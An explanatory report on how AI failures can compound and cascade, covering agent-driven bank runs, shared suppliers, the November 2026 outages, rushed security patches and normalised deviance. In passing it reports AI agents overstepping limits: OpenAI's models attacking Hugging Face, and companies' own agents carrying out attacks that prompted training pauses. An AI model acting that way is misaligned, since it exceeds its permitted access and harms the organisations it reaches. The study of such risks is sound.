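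Two points still hold after the criticism. Complexity and tight coupling make a particular design more dangerous, and engineers can often choose less of both, usually by giving up some efficiency. These points are more useful for AI than a verdict on the whole technology. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that applying Perrow to an AI system requires describing the interactions in that system. For the aerospace supplier, this would mean listing what its agent can read, what it can change and how long somebody would need to stop it.

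### Runs and sell-offs by AI agents

Work on AI and cascades is most developed in finance, because central banks were already watching for runs and crashes. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November 2026 that AI agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). A bank that has a week to meet withdrawals can sell assets or borrow, but a bank whose customers' agents all move their deposits within an hour may fail even though its loans are good. This is tight coupling in Perrow's sense, and it can happen without any agent making an error.

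Whether AI agents would start a run seems to depend on how they work. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agents in simulations. Agents trained with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, coordinated closely but were prone to extreme runs. Runs were less frequent among agents based on large language models, but these agents behaved differently from one another and were hard to predict.

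In this ECB bulletin, the Q-learning agents coordinated on an outcome the researchers call "lose-lose", in which investors pull out of a fund and all end up worse off. Economists usually worry that algorithms will coordinate to keep prices high, which at least benefits the sellers. A plausible reason for the lose-lose outcome is that an agent that waits while others leave does so badly that it learns never to wait. The results suggest that "AI traders" should not be discussed as if they were all alike. However, they come from simulations, and a real market would mix both kinds of agent with people and older programs.

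Trading agents could also spread losses through prices. If many agents sell the same asset after the same news, its price falls, and the fall may lead others to sell. The Bank of England has warned about such herding since at least April 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, the Bank wrote in a paper that AI could make markets more efficient but could also lead firms to take similar positions and sell together under stress.

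A year later the Bank of England was running simulations. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, answered that the Bank was working with other countries to test whether herding by AI agents could amplify a sell-off. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that by November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was also examining how interactions between agents at different institutions might affect markets.

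The committee has come close to endorsing the popular view that risks compound. Sky News' *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the committee said several weaknesses in the financial system had become more likely to cause problems at the same time, "potentially amplifying their combined impacts". But the committee was discussing the whole economy, including energy prices after a war, and it concluded that the British financial system had remained resilient. Its statement is an informed judgment about what could happen, and none of these warnings describes a crash that AI agents have already caused.

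### When a shared fault starts the cascade

A shared supplier adds to the danger because its failure can affect several banks at once. Weistroffer (2026) studied this for the European Central Bank in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. According to a summary in EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even if one uses it to score loans and another to detect fraud.

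The ten banks show how a common cause and a cascade can combine. When all ten are linked and one or two of them lose 4 each, only those banks default. But if a fault at a shared supplier costs three banks 4 each on the same day, all ten default, because the three are short by 9 in total and the other seven have only 7 to spare. If the losses had come years apart, with time to rebuild reserves in between, only those three banks would have failed. This is compounding in the strict sense, and it appears only at the third loss, so a regulator who had seen one or two banks fail would have had no sign of it.

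The size of reserves matters as much as the number of losses. If each bank kept 0.8 in reserve instead of 1, a loss of 9 at a single bank would bring down all ten instead of one. Firms that use AI might cut these reserves, since better forecasts would let a company hold less stock or a bank hold less cash. Each cut may be sensible judging by normal days. Better forecasts could also give firms earlier warning of trouble, so AI could make failures either more or less likely to spread.

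Manual fallback is also a reserve. In the network model, the system was damaged but survived when half the nodes had a backup, and failed completely when none did. An organisation loses this reserve if it lets go of the people who could do an AI agent's work by hand, as the aerospace supplier might. The easiest way to check whether any of it is left is to switch the agent off for an afternoon and see whether the staff can do its work.

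### Power grids and other infrastructure

The evidence on AI in infrastructure consists mostly of scenarios. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes an imagined power grid in which AI agents buy and sell electricity. The agents might herd and make prices swing, or learn to keep prices high without agreeing to. In another part of the scenario, agents of different designs produce chaotic prices just by reacting to one another. The paper bases these cases on existing studies of AI systems and describes research on such risks as only beginning. The scenarios are useful as a list of things to test, but they don't show how likely any of them is. The technology outages of November 2026 are an obvious place to look for a real cascade.

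To test a grid in advance, an operator would need details that the network model takes as given: which control systems call on which AI service, which data centres run that service, which substations supply those data centres, and how long each can run alone. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, notes that failure in an isolated network grows smoothly with the damage, while interdependent networks can collapse abruptly. The grid and the AI service could therefore each pass separate tests that miss the threshold at which the two fail together.

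Air traffic control offers one possible model for a remedy. Breeden has said that financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports her doubts about relying on a person to check everything agents do. Air traffic controllers do not check every movement of an aircraft either, but they keep aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a mistake. A cap on how much money an agent may move in an hour would also leave time for correction, as would a rule that a power station must be able to run for a day without its AI. Both rules would impose a burden even on days when nothing fails. A cap would also delay customers with good reasons to hurry, and if they knew about it, some might start withdrawing earlier.

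## The technology outages of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the American air traffic system halted departures nationwide. It was one of nine technology failures that made the news in six days, and many people blamed AI. The failures might have been a coincidence, shared a cause, spread from one organisation to the next, or resulted from an interaction between the people who use AI to find software flaws and those who repair them.

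### Six days of failures

*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collects the first reports on all nine outages. Investigators and officials have since added detail on some of them.

| Began | What failed | Stated cause | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov | Microsoft 365 (email and office software) | Hidden defect in a network fix, heavier traffic, reduced server capacity | Company's preliminary review |
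| 13 Nov | US flights | New router flooded the network | Preliminary official finding, which the contractor partly disputes |
| 13 Nov | Workday (payroll software) | Backup site wrote to live databases | Known through customers and the press |
| 13 Nov | Anthropic's Claude | None given | Unknown |
| 16 Nov | United Airlines | "Technology" problem | No detail |
| 16 Nov | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in its own hardware systems | Short company statement |
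| 17 Nov | Apple services | Internal update | Short company statement |
| 17 Nov | National Security Agency (NSA) internal network | Patches for flaws in the programming language PHP | Named official and several other sources |
| 17 Nov | Marriott sign-ins | "Technical issue" | No detail |

The Microsoft failure lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). Microsoft had begun deploying the faulty network fix over the summer. The company said AI and agents did not cause the outage. But Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani note in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that Microsoft did not immediately say what the fix was for, so it is unclear whether it was a security patch.

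The grounding of flights has the best-documented cause. Bryan Bedford, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress on 1 December that the trouble began on 21 October, when a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas (NPR, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). The technician returned on 13 November and forced the change through, not realising that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. This set off what Bedford called "a cascading event on a backup copper line". The network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to the FAA (cited in Scribner, *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*, 2026). Airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights that day, though about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

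L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new one, believes it worked as the installer had configured it, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes Bedford's explanation, a "bad installation", as still only the preliminary root cause, and none of the three accounts involves AI.

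Officials said technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without any problems. That record doesn't rule out a 4% chance of failure per installation, because at that rate 68 installations in a row would still succeed about 6% of the time.

Only the NSA's outage has a confirmed link to AI, and the link is indirect. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, which runs websites worldwide. On 21 October American agencies told organisations to update PHP immediately or take their systems offline, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*. Four weeks later the NSA's internal network for classified messages failed, and the disruption lasted three days, according to Matishak's *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (2026). The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine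 maintenance", but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up after the PHP patches. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who agree with him.

### How unusual the week was

The technician's first attempt in Arkansas and the PHP warning both date from 21 October, but there is no sign that they were connected. With enough events, some dates will match by chance. How surprising a cluster of outages is depends on how often outages normally happen.

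Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints about online services, typically counts five major outages in 30 days, according to Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*. That is 1.17 a week. If outages occur independently at a constant average rate *λ*, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* of them:

P(*k*) = *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup>*λ*<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

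At the usual rate, any given week has an 11% chance of at least three major outages and a 3% chance of at least four. But people noticed this week because it was bad, so a fairer measure is the chance of at least one such week in a year. That chance is 99.8% for three or more major outages and 80% for four or more.

Downdetector had counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than usual. Even if all three fell in the same week, that would be an ordinary coincidence. Americans sent the site nearly 6 million problem reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But some week in any year will have the highest total, and one failure at a company as large as Microsoft can produce many reports.

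The grounding was much rarer. It was the third nationwide ground stop in 25 years, or about a 1-in-430 chance in any week. But when one does happen, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least two major outages occur in the same week for unrelated reasons.

The calculation looks very different if it starts from Hochstein's nine incidents, because there is no published rate for technology failures that make national news. The result depends almost entirely on what one assumes:

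| Usual number of such incidents a week | Chance of nine or more in a given week | Chance of at least one such week in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 890,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 6 | 15% | over 99.9% |

The higher rates are more plausible than they may seem. Trouble signing in to a hotel chain's website would get little attention in most weeks, but by 17 November reporters were looking for such stories, so the count of nine partly reflects how hard people were looking.

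Coincidence and AI could both be part of the explanation. If a rush to patch software made every organisation a little more likely to break something, outages would cluster more often even though none caused another. At double the usual rate, the chance of three or more major outages in a week would be 41% instead of 11%. Downdetector's monthly count is evidence against an increase that large, since three or fewer outages in 30 days would happen 27% of the time at the usual rate but only 1% of the time at double. The count is weaker evidence about patching in particular, because the one outage that officials have tied to a patch was on a classified network, whose users are unlikely to report problems on a public website.

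### Cascades and common causes

Failures did cascade within individual outages. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that such failures resemble a broken traffic light, where drivers turn into the surrounding streets until the whole area is gridlocked. At Microsoft, a bug, heavier traffic and reduced capacity together overwhelmed recovering servers. The FAA's flood of signals started on a backup line, and Workday's disaster recovery site damaged the databases it was meant to protect. Both cases fit Leveson and colleagues' warning that backups have limits.

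There is much less evidence that failures cascaded from one organisation to another. JPMorgan Chase's bug delayed payments involving other banks, but the known faults began in separate places. Nobody has shown, for instance, that the FAA's routers relied on anything Microsoft runs.

A common cause is easier to find for the October outages. *PHP Vulnerability Fallout After European Government Websites Go Offline* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that the PHP flaws led to the suspension of government websites in Europe, so one set of flaws in one programming language took down several services at about the same time. Of the November outages, only the NSA's has been publicly linked to PHP.

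Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin blamed a broader common cause, new technology pushed "on top of really old computer systems" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). This describes the FAA's network well. But those computers were already old in September, so their age alone cannot explain why so much broke in the same six days.

Mullin also suggested that AI systems that write and change code might be contributing. This is plausible because AI lets engineers produce code faster than colleagues can review it, and David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, told Walker that organisations are cutting out cross-checks and stress tests. However, no stated cause of the nine outages mentions AI-written code, and Fong-Jones thinks it had nothing to do with them.

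### From AI-found flaws to broken patches

The most developed argument linking AI to the outages has four steps. AI finds flaws in old software. Attackers race to exploit them while defenders race to repair them. Defenders therefore install patches with less testing, and some of the patches break the systems they were meant to protect.

There is good recent evidence for the first step. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.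 The PHP flaws came to light after that review, as did a serious bug in Java, another widely used language. The security start-up Calif said in November that it had found the Java bug with AI's help. Both discoveries suggest that the practical gain is real, though "with AI's help" could mean many things. A rise in the number of reported flaws would be weaker evidence, because the number goes up whenever more people look, and a trivial flaw counts as much as one in PHP.

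Epoch AI's finding about exploits is more relevant to the second step. A patch endangers anyone who has not installed it, because attackers can study its changes to find the flaw it fixes. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe a Google report from November which found that hackers now use language models for this. One organisation's repair can therefore raise the risk to others that are slower to install it. Defenders also had only a short head start over outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company launched a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, about two months after Mythos Preview, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

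The evidence for the third step includes a statement by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. He said that AI tools were finding bugs at "breakneck" speed and that fear of hackers forced the company to deploy fixes "instantaneously", without the careful testing of the past. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) relays this from the *New York Times*. It also cites one of the newspaper's reporters, Dustin Volz, who says that companies used to save patches for weekend nights but now install them midweek, when a mistake affects more people. None of the nine outages began on the weekend of 14 and 15 November. That fits Volz's account, but people are also less likely to notice some failures, such as a broken payroll system, on a weekend.

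The evidence gets thin at the fourth step. Clayton's account of the NSA outage supports it directly, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that work on the PHP flaws caused some other, limited outages. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) relays a much stronger claim from the *Washington Sun*, which had three sources who said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that such patches caused the week's outages. This may be right about some of the banks' troubles, but it can't be right about all nine incidents, since the FAA was replacing copper wire and Workday's trouble came from its backup site. Apart from those two and the NSA outage, six remain, and nobody has said publicly whether a security patch was involved in them. So the chain accounts for at least one of the nine outages and at most seven. Executives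 also have some reason to prefer the patch explanation, because an urgent security fix is a more respectable cause of an outage than an ordinary mistake.

Where the chain does hold, the actors really do interact. If nobody wanted to attack the NSA, it could have tested its patches for months. If AI had not helped to find the flaws, there would have been less to patch in October. Whether patching quickly is worse than waiting depends on the break-ins it prevents. Suppose that two weeks of testing would cut the chance that a patch brings down a network from 5% to 1%, but would leave a 2% chance of a break-in that does ten times as much harm as an outage. The average harm would then equal 0.05 outages if the patch is installed at once and 0.21 if it is delayed. On these invented numbers, the defenders are right to hurry, even though hurrying causes five times as many outages and the public doesn't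 see the break-ins it prevents.

### What officials and security experts expect

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and the companies agreed. Mullin said he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack. These statements are consistent with what is known about the causes, but they leave open the possibility that defenders broke their own systems while hurrying to keep attackers out, which would not count as a cyberattack. Senator Mark Warner, who criticised the administration's lack of interest in the problem, thought the disruptions were probably unintended consequences of efforts to make systems safer.

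Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity expert, expects more outages. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarises her scenario, in which AI finds flaws faster than people can investigate and patch them, and systems break in the rush to keep up. People are using the phrase "Software Beirut" for a period of cascading failures, many of them self-inflicted, that could get worse before it gets better. VandeHei and Allen say the outages are most likely the first true wave of unintended consequences from powerful AI. That claim is too strong, given that the week's most dramatic event began with a router in Arkansas, but Perlroth's forecast does not depend on this one week. John Herrman of *New York* magazine, quoted in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), thinks the cluster is probably a "lumpy coincidence" but still expects outages to become routine.

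Officials and AI experts who share Perlroth's view expect the disruption to last for months, long enough to check whether major outages have become more frequent. At Downdetector's usual rate, there would be about 15 in 90 days. If the rate had doubled, there would be a 92% chance of seeing 23 or more, compared with 3% if it had not changed. A 20% rise would take nearly five years to detect with the same confidence. Even a clear rise would not show that patches were responsible unless companies disclosed whether the change behind each outage was a security fix and how long they had tested it.

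## Whether failure grows as AI spreads

People who predict that AI failures will grow often confuse cumulative risk with the failure rate. Cumulative risk is the chance that at least one failure has happened since some starting date, and it rises with time whenever the failure rate is above zero. The failure rate is the chance of failure in the coming period, and it can rise, stay steady or fall while cumulative risk grows. For example, the longer a bank operates, the more likely it is to have had at least one major outage, even if outages never become more frequent.

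### Cumulative risk and the failure rate

If *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the failure rates in successive years, then

P(at least one failure in *T* years) = 1 − (1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *h*<sub>T</sub>)

This is the formula for the town's three medical programs, with years in place of programs. The years don't have to be independent, because each rate is conditional on nothing having failed earlier.

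Suppose some serious AI failure has a 1% chance of happening in the first year. The later risk depends heavily on how the rate then changes:

| Failure rate | Rate in year 20 | Cumulative risk after 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a tenth each year | 0.14% | 8% | 9% |
| Stays at 1% | 1% | 18% | 33% |
| Rises by a tenth each year | 6.1% | 44% | 99% |

If the yearly chance of failure starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the chance of ever having a failure is about 9.5%. It cannot exceed the sum of the yearly chances, 1% + 0.9% + 0.81% and so on, which approaches 10%. So a risk that continues indefinitely does not always make disaster inevitable.

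A slower decline gives no such ceiling. If the rate is 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so on, a failure is certain to happen eventually. But the cumulative risk would take roughly 10<sup>30</sup> years to reach 50%, so this certainty has no practical importance. A steady percentage rise cannot continue indefinitely. A rate that started at 1% and grew by a tenth of itself each year would pass 100% in year 50.

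The three cases are also hard to tell apart early on. After five years the cumulative risks are 4%, 5% and 6%. An observer who saw no failure in that time would therefore have almost no evidence about which case applied, although the difference over 20 years is large.

### The argument for growth

The argument that failure grows as AI spreads has four premises:

1. People and organisations use AI for more and more decisions.
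2. Every use keeps some chance of systematic failure.
3. Developers remove flaws more slowly than people add uses.
4. AI failures are linked, so they tend to happen together or to spread.

The first three premises concern the number of failures, which is

total failures = number of uses × failures per use

If the number of uses doubles, failures per use must halve to keep the total number of failures the same. The last premise is about how bad the worst days are. Links can cause many failures to happen on the same day without raising the total, as the shared supplier did in the town.

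AI use is clearly growing. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that 88% of organisations have adopted AI and that generative AI, which produces text and images, reached more than 53% of the population within three years. It is much less clear how fast AI is entering decisions where mistakes are dangerous.

The chance of a systematic failure in any one use is the chance that the user meets the conditions that trigger it. One repair can fix every copy, so that chance could in principle fall towards zero. In practice, people keep finding new uses, which bring new conditions that may trigger failures.

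People are also giving agents longer tasks. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. An agent that goes wrong on 0.1% of steps will go wrong at least once in about 10% of tasks with 100 steps and 63% of tasks with 1,000 steps, if its errors are independent and it never corrects them. Failures per task can therefore rise even as the agent becomes more reliable at each step.

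Earlier sections gave evidence that failures are linked, through correlated errors, shared suppliers and cascades. Trout and colleagues add that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the third premise, which compares two speeds.

### Uses against failures per use

Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar comparison between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them. Sienicki and Sienicki define the gap as

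*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

and note that it widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They add that nobody has agreed units for either quantity, and that a widening gap alone does not establish that control is inadequate. Safeguards may have margin to spare, or an unchanging gap may already be too wide.

Uses and failures are easier to count. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, and colleagues built an index of incidents from incident databases, lawsuits and two AI companies' disclosures. They also built an index of usage from user numbers, messages, the volume of text that models processed and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew nearly fourfold and the usage index about 19-fold.

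Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80%, but they would have had to fall by about 95% to keep the total number of incidents steady. If these figures are right, AI became much safer to use but still caused more incidents in total. The lower rate matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot, while people who run courts or hospitals may care more about the total.

The figures depend heavily on which data are included, though. When the researchers left out any one data series, incidents per unit of usage in 2025 ranged from 11% to 31% of the 2023 level. The only comparison within a single company showed a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's actions against harmful content grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, a fall of about 12% per message. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because a company that invests more in detection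 will find more violations. Trout and colleagues also suspect that the media increasingly ignore routine failures, which would make the overall improvement look larger than it was. They say the data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions.

The number of failures also doesn't measure how much harm each one does. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths. If the number of incidents doubles and the average harm rises by half, the total harm triples.

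But a more severe worst case is weak evidence that the average incident is becoming more harmful. The worst of 400 incidents will usually be worse than the worst of 100, even if the typical incident hasn't changed. Better evidence for rising severity is that AI systems have gained more power to act. An agent with access to a company's files can delete them, unlike a chatbot that can only reply to users.

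### Counting pairs of systems

A common argument holds that AI systems must interact more as they spread, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of systems. Among *n* systems there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

possible pairs. The town's three medical programs make three pairs, and a thousand programs would make 499,500. Doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If every pair had the same small chance of causing trouble, trouble would grow with the square of the number of systems.

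But most pairs, like the clinic in Norway and the shop in Peru, never interact. If each system exchanges data with six others, a thousand systems have 3,000 links, or 0.6% of the possible pairs. Doubling the number of systems then only doubles the number of links. Links would grow with the square of the number of systems only if each new system interacted with a fixed share of the existing ones.

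A failure can reach many systems even when there are few links between them. When links form at random, a large connected group appears once systems average more than one link each, and a failure may then spread far through intermediaries. If a thousand systems all rent one model, they have only a thousand links to the supplier, but a fault there can reach all of them. The average number of links and the reliance on hubs are therefore better guides to danger than the number of possible pairs.

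AI agents may turn more of the possible pairs into actual connections, since an agent with internet access can contact almost any online service. OpenAI's models made such a connection when they attacked Hugging Face, and a map of the planned connections between the two companies' systems would not have included it.

### Drift into failure

The failure rate can also rise because people gradually take less care, even if the technology gets no worse. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how pressure to save money and effort pushes an organisation towards the limits of safe operation, often without anyone knowing exactly where those limits are. Each small compromise makes the next one easier to justify, a process the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls "drift into failure".

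The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar pattern when she studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. She called it the normalisation of deviance, in which a practice that breaks safety norms comes to seem normal because nothing bad has happened yet. This can happen without anyone being reckless, as the managers who approved the launch believed it was safe.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. In their account of *Challenger*, engineers had documented damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights, and managers took each safe return as a sign that the damage was tolerable. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted to wait for warmer weather had to prove that flying was dangerous, whereas managers had once needed to show that it was safe.

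Boeing's 737 MAX became riskier through gradual changes to its design. A program called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down, began as a minor system for rare conditions. Boeing gradually gave it more authority and made it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor data triggered MCAS. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf.

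A safe flight is some evidence of safety, though often very little. Barkett and colleagues therefore go too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. The shuttle programme lost *Challenger* on its 25th mission. Even if every launch had a 1-in-50 chance of disaster, 24 in a row would succeed 62% of the time. Managers could reasonably have become slightly more confident after 24 safe flights, but not nearly confident enough to ignore the damaged seals.

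The researchers see similar pressures at AI companies, which compete to release models, cite past releases as evidence of safety, and largely write and enforce their own safety rules. If the companies loosen their standards after every uneventful release, the chance of failure per release will rise, as in the bottom row of the table, until an accident or an outsider stops them.

There is no proof yet that this drift is happening. Barkett and colleagues concede that revised safety policies and the resignations of safety researchers are consistent with drift, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They propose telling the two apart by looking at what prompts changes to safety policies. The changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are drifting, in which case the policy language should also become more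 permissive.

The training pauses of summer 2026 look more like learning, because they followed attacks by the companies' own agents. But one summer is too short a record for the test, and companies can respond well to a dramatic break-in while still getting used to smaller problems.

Barkett and colleagues chose their historical cases from among disasters, so the cases cannot show how often drift ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalised deviance in every industry it examined, including oil and gas, nuclear power, healthcare, rail and aviation. This suggests that drift is common, but it also weakens the case that drift causes a lasting rise in accidents. Airlines carry many more passengers than they did in the 1970s, and far fewer of them die in crashes. An industry's failure rate can therefore fall for decades even while particular companies drift, perhaps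 because accidents and inspections keep undoing the drift.

### Finding and fixing flaws

Software engineers have models in which the failure rate falls as people use a program more. In a well-known one, which Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published in 1979, a program starts with a limited number of flaws, and programmers remove each flaw after it causes a failure. The expected number of failures after *u* uses is

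*m*(*u*) = *a*(1 − *e*<sup>−*bu*</sup>)

where *a* is the expected number of flaws at the start and *b* is the chance that a given flaw causes a failure in any one use.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure per use, and flaws are repaired when they cause failures. On average, the first million uses cause about 63 failures, the second million 23 and the third million 9, whereas every million would cause 100 without repairs. The average total never exceeds 100, however widely the program spreads. Faster adoption only makes the same failures happen sooner, which is close to the opposite of the growth argument.

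The model requires that people notice every failure, trace it to its flaw and repair that flaw without creating another. AI often doesn't meet these conditions. A biased loan decision may look like an ordinary refusal, so nobody reports it. An error in a language model usually can't be traced to a single line of code that a programmer can correct. Developers also replace their models often, and each new model may have new flaws.

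A small change to the model allows for this. If a developer removes a share *r* of the remaining flaws each year and introduces *n* new ones, the number of flaws settles at *n*/*r*. For example, a developer who removes half each year and adds 20 will end up with 40. New models then keep the failure rate per use above zero, but they do not make it grow without limit. But once the number of flaws settles, total failures grow as fast as use does.

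Other industries have done better. Trout and colleagues describe how American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled confidential records of malpractice claims, worked out what had gone wrong and spread better practices. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, so the number of operations could have grown almost tenfold without any increase in deaths. The risk of serious injury or death in a car rollover is 27% lower in models from 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, partly because an insurers' institute rated how well cars protected their occupants.

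Such cases show that an industry can become safer per use as it spreads, but the improvement took deliberate work. In aviation, for example, pilots can report near misses in confidence, and independent investigators publish their findings in full. Trout and colleagues also picked their examples to show what insurance can achieve, so the examples are not a fair sample of technologies.

AI might improve faster than these industries did. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of development, use and learning takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with about ten years for cars and 45 for aeroplanes. A short cycle lets developers correct flaws sooner but also introduce new ones sooner. Its benefit depends on whether they learn from one version before releasing the next.

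### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that society will have time to learn. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. New AI methods may appear quickly, but companies have to turn them into products, and people have to reorganise their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to take decades and to be slowest where errors have serious consequences.

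If they are right, the most dangerous uses grow slowly and failures per use have time to fall. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge that automated trading may have contributed to, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. Careless companies can also lose out in the market. In self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit.

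*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives a more formal reason why slow growth helps. It describes a technology that may turn out to be harmful, and shows that expanding its use gradually lets people learn whether it is. Slow growth also gives them time to reduce the harm through new laws or safety research. The paper allows for harms that become harder to reduce once the technology is widely used, in which case the same fix does less good if it comes late.

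One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggests that caution doesn't always work. They describe a widely sold program from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. The program was used on patients before anyone found the fault, even though hospitals are among the most heavily regulated places to use AI.

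People disagree about how fast AI is spreading partly because they count different things. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having access to a tool is not the same as using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. By the same logic, the finding that 88% of organisations have adopted AI is weak evidence of how much they rely on it.

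Spending is a better, though imperfect, measure of reliance. According to Trout and colleagues, businesses' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. Much of that spending could be for low-risk work such as drafting emails, so the increase does not refute the claim that dangerous uses spread slowly.

Critics doubt that past technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will spread. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a common reason for expecting faster adoption, which is that very capable systems might learn on the job and solve the problems that slow their own adoption, while competition gives companies less time to hesitate. The same report concludes that current figures fit both views. Electricity took decades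 to raise productivity measurably, so weak economic effects today could mean either slow integration or the early stage of a large change.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects would not make AI similar to earlier technologies. That may be true, but it matters less here because gradual effects would give people time to find flaws either way.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in highly consequential tasks. The most direct challenge to their view comes from *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky published in December 2026. It argues that AI is becoming essential to managing American power, transport and communications, and that adoption is outrunning safeguards. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to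 attacks they still struggle with. If the study is right, AI is no longer spreading slowly in some of the areas where it was expected to spread most slowly. Figures on how many control decisions AI now makes, and how easily staff could take over, would help to show whether it is.

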